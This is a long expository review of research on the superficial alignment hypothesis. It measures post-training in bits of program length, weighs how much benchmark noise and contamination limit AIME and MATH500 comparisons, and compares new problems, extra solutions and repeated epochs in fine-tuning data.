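The studies so far measure training data by counting examples, so a three-line solution to a school problem counts as much as a trace of ten thousand tokens. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count bits instead. They argue that supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have been disputing a claim nobody had defined. Their definition is based on how much information a pretrained model needs, beyond its own weights, to reach a given score. For school mathematics, they find a few hundred bytes are enough for a fairly good score, though not the best one.

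Supporters have defended the hypothesis in three seemingly unrelated ways. Some, like the LIMO and s1 teams, trained on few examples. Others changed only a few parameters, for instance with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices, usually less than 1% of its size. A third group changed no parameters and got good answers from a base model by writing the prompt carefully. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all three as ways of writing a short program that turns a pretrained model into a good solver, so the three can be compared by program length.

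### Task complexity and adaptability

A task T has a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. In GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score on the task is its expected score on a random input, which here is simply its accuracy. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target:

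C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school word problems without any help would presumably be very long, because it has to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it could call on a language model. The conditional complexity therefore gives the program free access to a model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

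The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) is at most b. For example, if an 8,000-bit program brings a model to 70% on GSM8K, the model is (8,000, 70%)-adaptable to GSM8K.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable, with relatively small b and relatively high δ, to many useful tasks that are complex on their own. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that "relatively" leaves the definition informal. They see no principled cutoff for "superficial", so they measure the whole trade-off between length and score.

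The definition of task complexity adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For task complexity, the program has to handle a distribution of inputs and may get some of them wrong.

### How to find short programs

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, but every working program gives an upper bound. If somebody finds a 5,000-bit program that reaches 70%, the complexity at 70% is at most 5,000 bits. The team therefore wrote many programs and kept those that no other program matched or beat on both length and score. Each consists of a Python script and a data file. Software libraries count as part of the computer and add nothing to the length. The data file can contain one of three things:

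- **Compressed training data.** The program decompresses a batch of examples, fine-tunes the model on it, and goes on to the next batch. It then answers the test problems with the fine-tuned model.
- **Adapter weights.** The team trains a LoRA adapter beforehand and stores its weights in the file, usually at 16 bits each. The program attaches the adapter to the model.
- **A compressed prompt.** The program decompresses a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before each test problem.

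The compression relies on the language model's predictions. Arithmetic coding uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model assigns probability p, so a token at 50% takes one bit and a token at 99% takes about 0.014. The total over a text is the same quantity as the SFT loss, expressed in bits. Text that the model already predicts well therefore adds very little to the program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied these methods to three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). For most experiments, they used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The mathematical examples came from MetaMath, a set of 395,000 that Yu and colleagues built from GSM8K and MATH. The best very short programs tended to come from prompts, the best medium-length ones from compressed training data, and the best of the longest ones from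 adapters.

### A few hundred bytes for school mathematics

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K test problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much storage as a short paragraph of plain text, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long (1.2 million bits) brought it to 78.4%, and programs much longer than that brought no substantial further improvement.

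Most of the 545 bytes are code. In a program that uses a prompt, the script takes up 463 bytes, which leaves about 80 for the compressed prompt. In one that fine-tunes on examples, the script takes up 354 bytes, which leaves about 190 for the compressed examples. That is too little data to teach arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B must have been able to solve most GSM8K problems already. Its starting score was probably low more because it didn't answer in the expected way than because it couldn't calculate.

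The results for translation were similar. With 3,992 bits, Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French rose from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

But 78.4% is not especially high for GSM8K. Llama-3.1 8B, a model a quarter the size of Olmo3-32B, reached 91.7% after fine-tuning on 14 million short solutions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information. Their experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning needs to add little information to reach about 70%, but it provides little evidence about higher scores, where most of the gains from larger training sets lie.

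The evidence is also incomplete for the other half of the definition, which requires the task to be complex without the model. The team could not measure this complexity, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems from scratch. The closest substitute is an experiment with randomly initialised weights, in which the best program found for an untrained Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. This makes it very plausible that pretraining supplies most of the information.

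### How post-training changes program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. To reach its best score on GSM8K, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits, and the pretrained SmolLM3 needed one of about 50 billion bits. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and post-training makes them much easier to reach.

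They caution that the developers of both models had included GSM8K training data in post-training, which could partly explain why such short programs were enough, since a model already trained on a task needs little further training. To separate the two effects, the team ran the same comparison on translation and on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Neither is a mathematical task, so the GSM8K result remains hard to interpret.

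Some of the change between the pretrained and post-trained versions may also come from intermediate training. If "pretrained" again means the end of the first stage, SmolLM3 processed another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training began, and Olmo3-7B processed another 150 billion.

The figure of 6.2 gigabytes is probably far more than SmolLM3 needed. It is about the space needed to store all 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains the entire fine-tuned model. A program could instead contain the compressed training data and repeat the fine-tuning. The paper puts the compressed data at about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same argument against a method that compresses the effect of fine-tuning to one bit per parameter, since for SmolLM3 even that would take a hundred times as much space as the data. By this reasoning,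 the pretrained models needed roughly 0.6 to 4 megabytes rather than gigabytes. Post-training still shortens the program a great deal, but by much less than the published figures suggest.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, a level that none of the team's programs reached from the pretrained version. The later training that produced this gain used a very large amount of data, including 37.5 billion tokens in post-training alone. The gain could reflect ability that the pretrained model already had but the team's programs failed to bring out, or ability that the later training added.

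### The reply to critics who expected quick saturation

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to predict that a few examples would saturate performance, and rejected it because scores kept rising along a power law. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the same reading to Lambert's introductory book on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They reply that the claim must include a target score, because a short program could still reach a good score on a task even if the last few points may require a great deal of information.

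On this view, a rising curve is expected, because a higher score takes more information. The reply also weakens the argument in *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* that refuting the hypothesis's corollary about small training sets refutes the hypothesis itself. The new definition has no such corollary, because it limits the length of the program, not the number of examples.

However, a claim compatible with every rising curve is hard to test. Someone who had set the limits in advance at one kilobyte and 70% would count the Olmo3-32B result as confirming the hypothesis. With limits of one kilobyte and 90%, the same result would not confirm it, but it would not refute it either, because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. The definition makes the disagreement more precise, but whether the hypothesis is confirmed still depends on which score counts as good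 enough.

Lambert's own objection also goes beyond saturation. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post on his blog Interconnects, he calls the hypothesis wrong, though he agrees with much of it. He thinks post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors the base model already has. He compares this to how a Formula 1 team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then improves the aerodynamics all year and often gains more that way than from one chassis to the next. He even interprets the 14-million-example curve of Toshniwal and colleagues as support for elicitation, because most of the improvement comes at the beginning.

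He objects to the word "superficial" and to the lesson that little data is enough. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a chat model substantially, but that the gains show up on a narrow set of chat evaluations and do not always carry over to harder tasks. He has similar doubts about LIMO and, to a lesser degree, s1. He also points out that a base model trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning starts to write long chains of reasoning and then scores higher on many reasoning tests. He considers this a change in the model's behavior and not merely in its style.

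The definition in terms of program length does not address this last point, because it measures how much information an adaptation adds, not whether the adaptation teaches a format, a fact or a method. *LIMA* claimed that post-training teaches mainly formats, but the restated hypothesis leaves out style and format. A short program could still add something new. For example, the rules of an unfamiliar card game may fit into a few hundred bytes, and a model that learns them has acquired knowledge it did not have.

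### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues had proposed a different definition. At every step, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last layer, the output layer, converts that list into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a change to the output layer alone can supply it, since such a change affects the choice of words but leaves all the earlier processing unchanged.

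They started from LLaMA-2 base models, froze everything except the output layer, and trained that layer to match the next-token probabilities of LLaMA-2-chat, Meta's post-trained version. This is a form of distillation, and for mathematics they used about 1,000 questions from GSM8K. Accuracy on the test was as follows:

| | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% |
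| Base model with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Post-trained chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered 58% of the improvement on average. One test problem was to find the total cost of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each kind correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but gave the sum as $894. The chat model got the same three amounts and the right total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that the superficial part of post-training improves the structure of answers, and that calculation and reasoning also require changes deeper in the model.

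Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, the programs were long because the output layer of a model this size has well over a hundred million parameters. The programs also scored well below others of the same length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a single linear layer can use it.

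They are right that the failure of this method does not rule out a short program. But Chen and colleagues ask which parts of the model have to change, whereas program length depends only on how compactly one can describe the change. A program that fine-tunes the whole model on a few compressed examples is very short, yet it alters every layer. An adaptation can therefore be superficial by one definition but not the other. The output-layer result is still evidence that better word choice alone does not make these models calculate reliably.

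### Short programs and small training sets

Program length is only a partial guide to how many solutions a developer should collect, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the finished program and not the work of finding it. Their adapters are small files, but they were trained on all 395,000 examples.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme case in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They developed a variant of LoRA in which a few trainable numbers, shared among many layers, control fixed random changes to the weights. Training just 13 of these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The numbers fit into 26 bytes, but the team needed all 7,500 training problems to find them.

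SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%, and Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because SFT makes the model imitate every token of a solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most one bit. For 7,500 problems with four attempts each over three epochs, that is at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

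If this explanation is right, the lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are probably well above the true minimum, since they built their programs from prompts and supervised training. They tried to find shorter programs by combining compressed data with a few trained parameters, but did not succeed, and they leave open whether this means their bounds are tight. The 26-byte figure is not directly comparable with their lengths, because it excludes code and because Morris and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, which may already have needed very little information.

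The same experiments cover contest problems, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test. Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 8,500 hard problems with different numbers of trainable parameters. They took the scores in the first and last rows from earlier work:

| Parameters trained | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 74.6% | 54.5% | 16.0% |
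| 196 | 76.6% | 57.5% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 78.2% | 62.5% | 20.0% |

With reinforcement learning, updating thirteen parameters achieved about three quarters of the gain from full training on each test. The restated hypothesis therefore seems to hold for contest problems too, as long as the target score is modest. But the same starting model reached 69.0% on AIME 2024 when Guha and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1.2 million long reasoning traces. Their test settings differed, since they measured 15.0% for the model before fine-tuning, but that difference can't explain most of a gap this large. There is no evidence yet that such a small update can match large-scale distillation.

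The small training sets also look larger when measured in bits. The thousand traces used to train s1 contain 4.7 million tokens. If each token compressed to one bit, which is a rough guess, the traces would take up almost four times as much space as the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K.

### Information that the model absorbs

Compressed training data contains many details that do not help with new problems, such as the names and numbers in a question. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to leave these out and count only what the model absorbs. They go through n training examples in order and add up the loss on each solution just before the model trains on it. They then subtract what n new solutions would cost under the finished model:

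EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on the i-th solution yᵢ to problem xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ are the parameters before training on it, and L_test(θ*) is the average loss of the finished model on new solutions. Suppose encoding 1,000 solutions during training takes 25,000 bits in total, and encoding each new solution with the finished model takes 20 bits. The excess description length is 25,000 − (1,000 × 20) = 5,000 bits. A program of the kind that Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote would have to store all 25,000 bits, plus the questions.

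When the training answers are random, the excess description length is close to zero however many bits the data takes up, because the model learns nothing that helps it predict new answers. Donoway and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish elicitation from teaching, which accuracy alone can't do reliably. They argue that the two cases follow different patterns as the training set grows, and that learning a format causes a brief early effect that is separate from acquiring an ability. That would fit the sharp drop in format errors that Raghavendra and colleagues saw within the first 100 examples. But Donoway and colleagues base their argument on proofs and toy models, and do not apply the measure to mathematical reasoning in a language model.

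## How much the benchmark scores can show

Researchers use test scores to measure what fine-tuning adds, and for long reasoning traces the main test has been a math contest with 30 problems. The case for small training sets rests partly on results where they score nearly as well as large sets on that contest, while the case for large sets rests partly on results where they score higher. Many of these differences are too small for the test to measure.

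### The margin of error on 30 problems

If a model answers each of N problems once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The standard error of a 50% score on 30 problems is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Larger tests give much more precise scores. The standard error is 1.1 points for a score of 93% on MATH500 and 3.5 points for a score of 57% on GPQA Diamond.

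Chance enters in two ways. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and the contest's organisers could have set 30 other problems. Suppose a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ and answers every problem n times. The variance of its average score is then

Var(score) = Var(pᵢ) / N + mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / (N·n)

More attempts shrink the sampling term on the right, but only more problems shrink the term on the left.

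Repeated tests in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) make it possible to estimate both terms for a real model. It averaged 27.7% on AIME 2024, and when its developers repeated an eight-attempt test 16 times on the same problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Working backwards from these figures gives the following standard errors, in points:

| Attempts per problem | From sampling | From the choice of problems | Total |
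|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

Ye and colleagues used 16 attempts for LIMO's AIME scores, which removes most of the sampling noise but only about a quarter of the total error. Most of the rest comes from the choice of the 30 problems. That error matters to anyone deciding how many training examples to collect, because they want to know how a model does on hard problems in general, not just on these 30.

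Some published intervals leave this part out. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) asks a model each contest question four times and calculates the error as if all the answers were independent. For the model above, that method would give 4.1 points, whereas the formula with both terms gives 6.5.

Related problems provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school problems from a collection that contains many variants of each template. When every problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The 30 problems of AIME 2024 all come from one year's contest, so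 no calculation based on them alone can show how two models would compare in another year. For example, s1.1 led s1 by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 23.3 points on AIME 2025.

Other recent work addresses the same weakness. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) proposes reducing the error on small mathematics tests by also using a model's judgments of which of two solutions is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) cites a study by the Machine Learning Society that found that many published gaps on accuracy benchmarks were within the noise.

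### A thousand examples against 59,000

Muennighoff and colleagues published intervals for their comparison of the selected thousand examples with the full pool, calculated with a paired bootstrap. A program draws 30 problems at random from the benchmark's 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the two models' scores. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because both models answer the same problems, those that both solve or both fail add nothing to the difference.

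The model trained on the full pool scored 3.3 points higher on AIME 2024, with an interval from −13.3 to +20.0. One would get this interval if the models had disagreed on seven problems, four solved only by the full-pool model and three only by the other. The additional 58,000 examples could therefore have helped a lot, made no difference, or done some harm. If two models kept disagreeing at this rate, narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 360 problems, or 12 years of AIME contests.

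The interval is −6.6 to +8.6 points on GPQA Diamond and −2.6 to +2.2 on MATH500. The full pool is therefore unlikely to add much more than two points on MATH500, though both models already score close to the maximum there.

The claim that selection matters has firmer support, at least on AIME. The model trained on a thousand examples spread evenly over subjects scored 23.3 points lower there than the model trained on the selected thousand, with an interval from 10.0 to 40.0. On the other two tests, the intervals for the same comparison include zero.

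All these intervals reflect only the choice of problems. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, and a bootstrap over problems does not measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training on the same examples.

The same caution applies to the data-size curve for LIMO. The gain on AIME 2024 between 800 and 2,000 examples amounts to two problems, which is weak evidence that more data still helped. The nearly flat stretch between 800 and 1,200 is equally weak evidence of a plateau. The largest differences are much more reliable. LIMO's gain over its starting model amounts to 14 problems, and the student that Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million traces solved ten or eleven more problems than the one they trained on 12,000.

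### One model, two starting scores

Ye and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 16.5% on AIME 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same model at 26.7%. Both teams used the same 30 problems but ran the test differently. Muennighoff and colleagues took a single answer to each problem at temperature 0, so the model always wrote the most probable next token. Ye and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem at temperature 0.7, which allows less probable tokens, and averaged the results. A score based on a single answer to each of 30 problems can easily be a few problems above or below the average score.

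On MATH500, the two teams measured 79.4% and 84.0%, although both took one answer at temperature 0. Something other than sampling must have caused the difference, such as the prompt, the software that ran the model, or the program that checked the answers.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such choices matter. They took nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and varied the test settings:

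- Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable results.
- Changing top-p moved scores by up to 8 points. This setting restricts each choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p.
- Lowering the limit on the length of an answer reduced accuracy, because it cut solutions off before they were complete.
- Leaving out the chat template, the markers that a developer places around each question in training, reduced the accuracy of instruction-tuned models.
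- Running the same model on five computing clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several runs.
- The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Answer checking also matters, since misreading one correct answer lowers a model's score by 3.3 points. Balunovic and colleagues check each answer with both a program and a language model, then inspect it by hand if the two disagree. When LIMO's long solutions ended in repetition, Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer. A stricter checker might have marked those solutions wrong.

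As a result, published AIME 2024 scores for the same model can differ by more than many of the effects in dispute:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.3% (quoted by Morris and colleagues) | 15.0% (Guha and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5% (Ye and colleagues) | 26.7% (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
| s1, without budget forcing | 35.0% (Guha and colleagues) | 50.0% (Muennighoff and colleagues) |
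| OpenThinker2-7B | 53.0% (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 60.7% (Guha and colleagues) |

A low starting score makes any training look better. The published version of LIMO gained 46.8 points over the baseline its own team measured, and would have gained 36.6 over the higher baseline. The gain is large either way, but smaller gains can disappear. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting model than its developer or independent testers had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model. They suspect that the discrepancies come from the prompt format, the way answers were extracted, the temperature and the token limit. The same problem can affect SFT studies, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to present its answer in the form the checker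 requires.

Hariri and colleagues recommend treating a model, its prompt, decoding settings, token budget and stopping rule as one system, and reporting the uncertainty of the whole system. Few studies in this dispute do this, so comparisons within one team's tests are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Which gains survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran each of their nine models 20 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the tokens a model samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Sampling alone cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points on 30 problems, so the 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test this small.

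They then retested many published models with the same software and the best settings they could find for each model, running each AIME contest ten times. In the retest, most of the gains developers had claimed from reinforcement learning on an already distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model were too small to distinguish from noise. One project, Open-RS, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement.

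Gains from SFT on reasoning traces held up much better. All the models in this table have 7 billion parameters and the same starting model:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% | 38.7% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 80.8% | 48.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 20.3% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 51.9% |
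| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 53.0% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 46.9% |

Every fine-tuned model beat the starting model on all four tests. The models trained on 1,000, 17,000 and 114,000 examples also had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so they give a better comparison of set sizes than results collected from separate papers, although their questions came from different sources. Going from 1,000 to 17,000 examples made no consistent difference on AIME but added about four points on both MATH500 and OlympiadBench, a set of 675 olympiad problems. Going from 1,000 to 114,000 added more than seven points on both of these larger tests, which is hard to attribute to chance. For student models of this size, the evidence that a larger set helps therefore does not depend on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

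OpenThinker2 did far better than OpenThinker on AIME but worse on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its developers overfitted their choice of data to the tests they reported. But a model that improves so much on contest problems would not normally get worse at easier ones, so a fault in checking the answers or a length limit could also be responsible.

The SFT models in this retest do not include the 32-billion-parameter versions of s1 and LIMO, which are the main evidence for small sets.

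### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model may also score well because it has seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for this by showing models only the beginning of a test problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. The researchers repeated this for whole benchmarks, showing the first 60% of each problem and counting exact completions:

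| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results are strong evidence that the Qwen models' pretraining data included many MATH500 problems and some from AIME 2024. If the models were just good at guessing how a problem ends, they should have managed it on the newer contests too. The LIMO and s1 teams removed test problems from their fine-tuning sets, but that cannot remove problems a starting model memorized in pretraining.

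Contamination of this kind affects every copy of the same starting model, so it does not automatically favor small or large training sets. But fine-tuning might make a model better at recalling stored solutions, which would look like elicited reasoning. Wu and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning, where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 but produced no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems. Contamination could also exaggerate differences between starting models. LIMO's best evidence for the importance of pretraining, the comparison of Qwen2.5 with Qwen1.5, used AIME 2024 and MATH500, which had less opportunity to enter the older model's training data. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the 54-point gap on AIME 2024, since even Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only six of the 30 problems. But the audit covered 7-billion-parameter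 models, and a 32-billion-parameter model may have memorized more.

Balunovic and colleagues check for contamination by testing models on competitions soon after they take place, and they report strong signs of it in AIME 2024. Most of the models in this dispute also score lower on AIME 2025, but Hochlehnert and colleagues consider that contest harder, so the drops do not measure contamination.

Gains over the starting model are more informative than raw scores, since a harder contest affects both models. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, two SFT models improved on both contests: s1.1 gained 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 13.7 on AIME 2025, and OpenThinker gained 18.2 and 18.7. LIMR, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025. The gains from SFT evidently do not depend on memorised test problems.

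Few of the original studies tested their models on problems newer than their training data. Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with s1.1 on AIME 2025, but their comparison of 59,000 examples with 1,000 used only the three older tests. Ye and colleagues included Chinese examinations from 2024 to limit contamination, but these took place before the team had finished its training set. Guha and colleagues held out AIME 2025, which is newer than their starting model, but their teacher model, QwQ-32B, came out a month after the contest. For short solutions, the retest on GSM1k provides a test on newer problems.

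All of these mathematics benchmarks are now too easy for the strongest models. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated and AIME 2024 as close to it. In their tests, GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, and OpenAI's much smaller GPT OSS 20B scored 89.2%. The scores of LIMO, s1 and the OpenThinker models are therefore useful for comparing training recipes, but they don't measure the state of the art.

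## What counts as more data: problems, solutions, difficulty, length or repetition

Most of the studies so far describe a training set by its number of examples. But a developer who wants more data can collect new problems, add further solutions to the old ones, choose harder problems, have the teacher write longer solutions, or train on the same set for more epochs. These quantities combine as follows:

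examples = problems × solutions per problem

tokens processed = examples × tokens per solution × epochs

updates = examples × epochs / batch size

The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each parameter update. The formulas do not include difficulty, but harder problems usually need longer solutions, which increase the number of tokens.

Studies that favor small sets and studies that favor large ones differ in several of these quantities at once. The table includes a figure for LIMO's epochs from Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*:

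| Training run | Problems | Solutions per problem | Epochs | Solutions processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, full set (Yuan and colleagues) | 7,473 | 1 | 3 | 22,000 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |
| LIMO | about 800 | 1 | 15 | 12,000 |
| OpenThoughts3 | up to 75,000 | 16 | 5 | 6 million |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, largest set | 383,000 | about 6 | 5 to 6 | 11 to 13 million |

LIMO has fewer examples than s1, but its model processed more than twice as many solutions in training.

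### New problems or new solutions to old ones

Liu and colleagues built seven SFT sets for AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, ranging from 36,000 examples, half in mathematics and half in programming, to 2.2 million. They used the same teacher and starting model throughout, and the distribution of solution lengths is similar in all seven sets. Many of the problems they had collected were easy, with solutions of about 2,000 tokens or fewer, so they discarded some of these at random. If length is a fair sign of difficulty, as they assume, the seven sets are about equally difficult.

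The first four sets contain one solution per problem, so they differ mainly in the number of problems. The fourth set added 16,000 mathematics problems to the third and raised the score by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025. From the fifth set on, the team also added solutions. With the fifth set, the student matched DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, scoring about 55% on AIME 2024. With the seventh, it reached 62.0%. The sixth and seventh sets contain similar problems, but the seventh has nearly twice as many solutions to each. The AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% with the sixth set to 49.3% with the seventh (the paper's main results give 48.4% for the final SFT model).

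To compare the two ways of adding data, Liu and colleagues fitted an equation to the results:

z = a log₂ x + b log₂ y + c

Here z is the average score on two AIME contests and two editions of LiveCodeBench, x is the number of problems, and y is the number of solutions per problem. The fitted values are a = 4.83 and b = 2.64, and the equation accounts for 98.9% of the variation in scores. The paper concludes that new problems help more than new solutions, and that adding solutions is a practical alternative once new problems become hard to find.

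Before fitting, the team rescaled both logarithms to have a standard deviation of one, so each coefficient also reflects how widely that quantity varied and can't be read as points gained per doubling. Between the smallest and largest sets, the number of problems grew about elevenfold (3.4 doublings) and the number of solutions per problem about sixfold (2.5 doublings). Dividing each coefficient by its range reduces the advantage of new problems from about 1.8 times to roughly 1.4 times.

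The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an equation with three constants can easily come close to seven points, and the three sets with several solutions per problem also have the most problems. Toshniwal and colleagues' experiment with short solutions held the total number of examples fixed, so it is better evidence that a varied set of problems matters.

### Repeating a small set

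Kopiczko and colleagues compared training once on many examples with training many times on a few, keeping the total amount of training fixed. They used three base models, Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and drew examples from Dolci SFT 7B, the set of long reasoning traces built for Olmo 3. The dataset covers mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They removed traces longer than 10,000 tokens and built nine sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller sets.

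The team trained with a batch size of one, so the number of updates equals the number of examples times the number of epochs. One epoch on 51,200 examples and 128 epochs on 400 examples both take 51,200 updates. The two runs use about the same compute, but the second needs less than 1% as many traces. Every run started from the base model and used the learning rate that worked best for one epoch on the largest set, so any bias from that learning rate should favor the large set.

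The table shows the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA for runs of 51,200 updates. Training token accuracy, in brackets, is the share of tokens in a sample of training solutions that match the model's most probable token.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% (78.8%) | 18.9% (79.4%) | 16.2% (81.5%) |
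| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% (84.1%) | 25.4% (84.2%) | 21.8% (88.5%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% (100%) | 34.4% (100%) | 18.7% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

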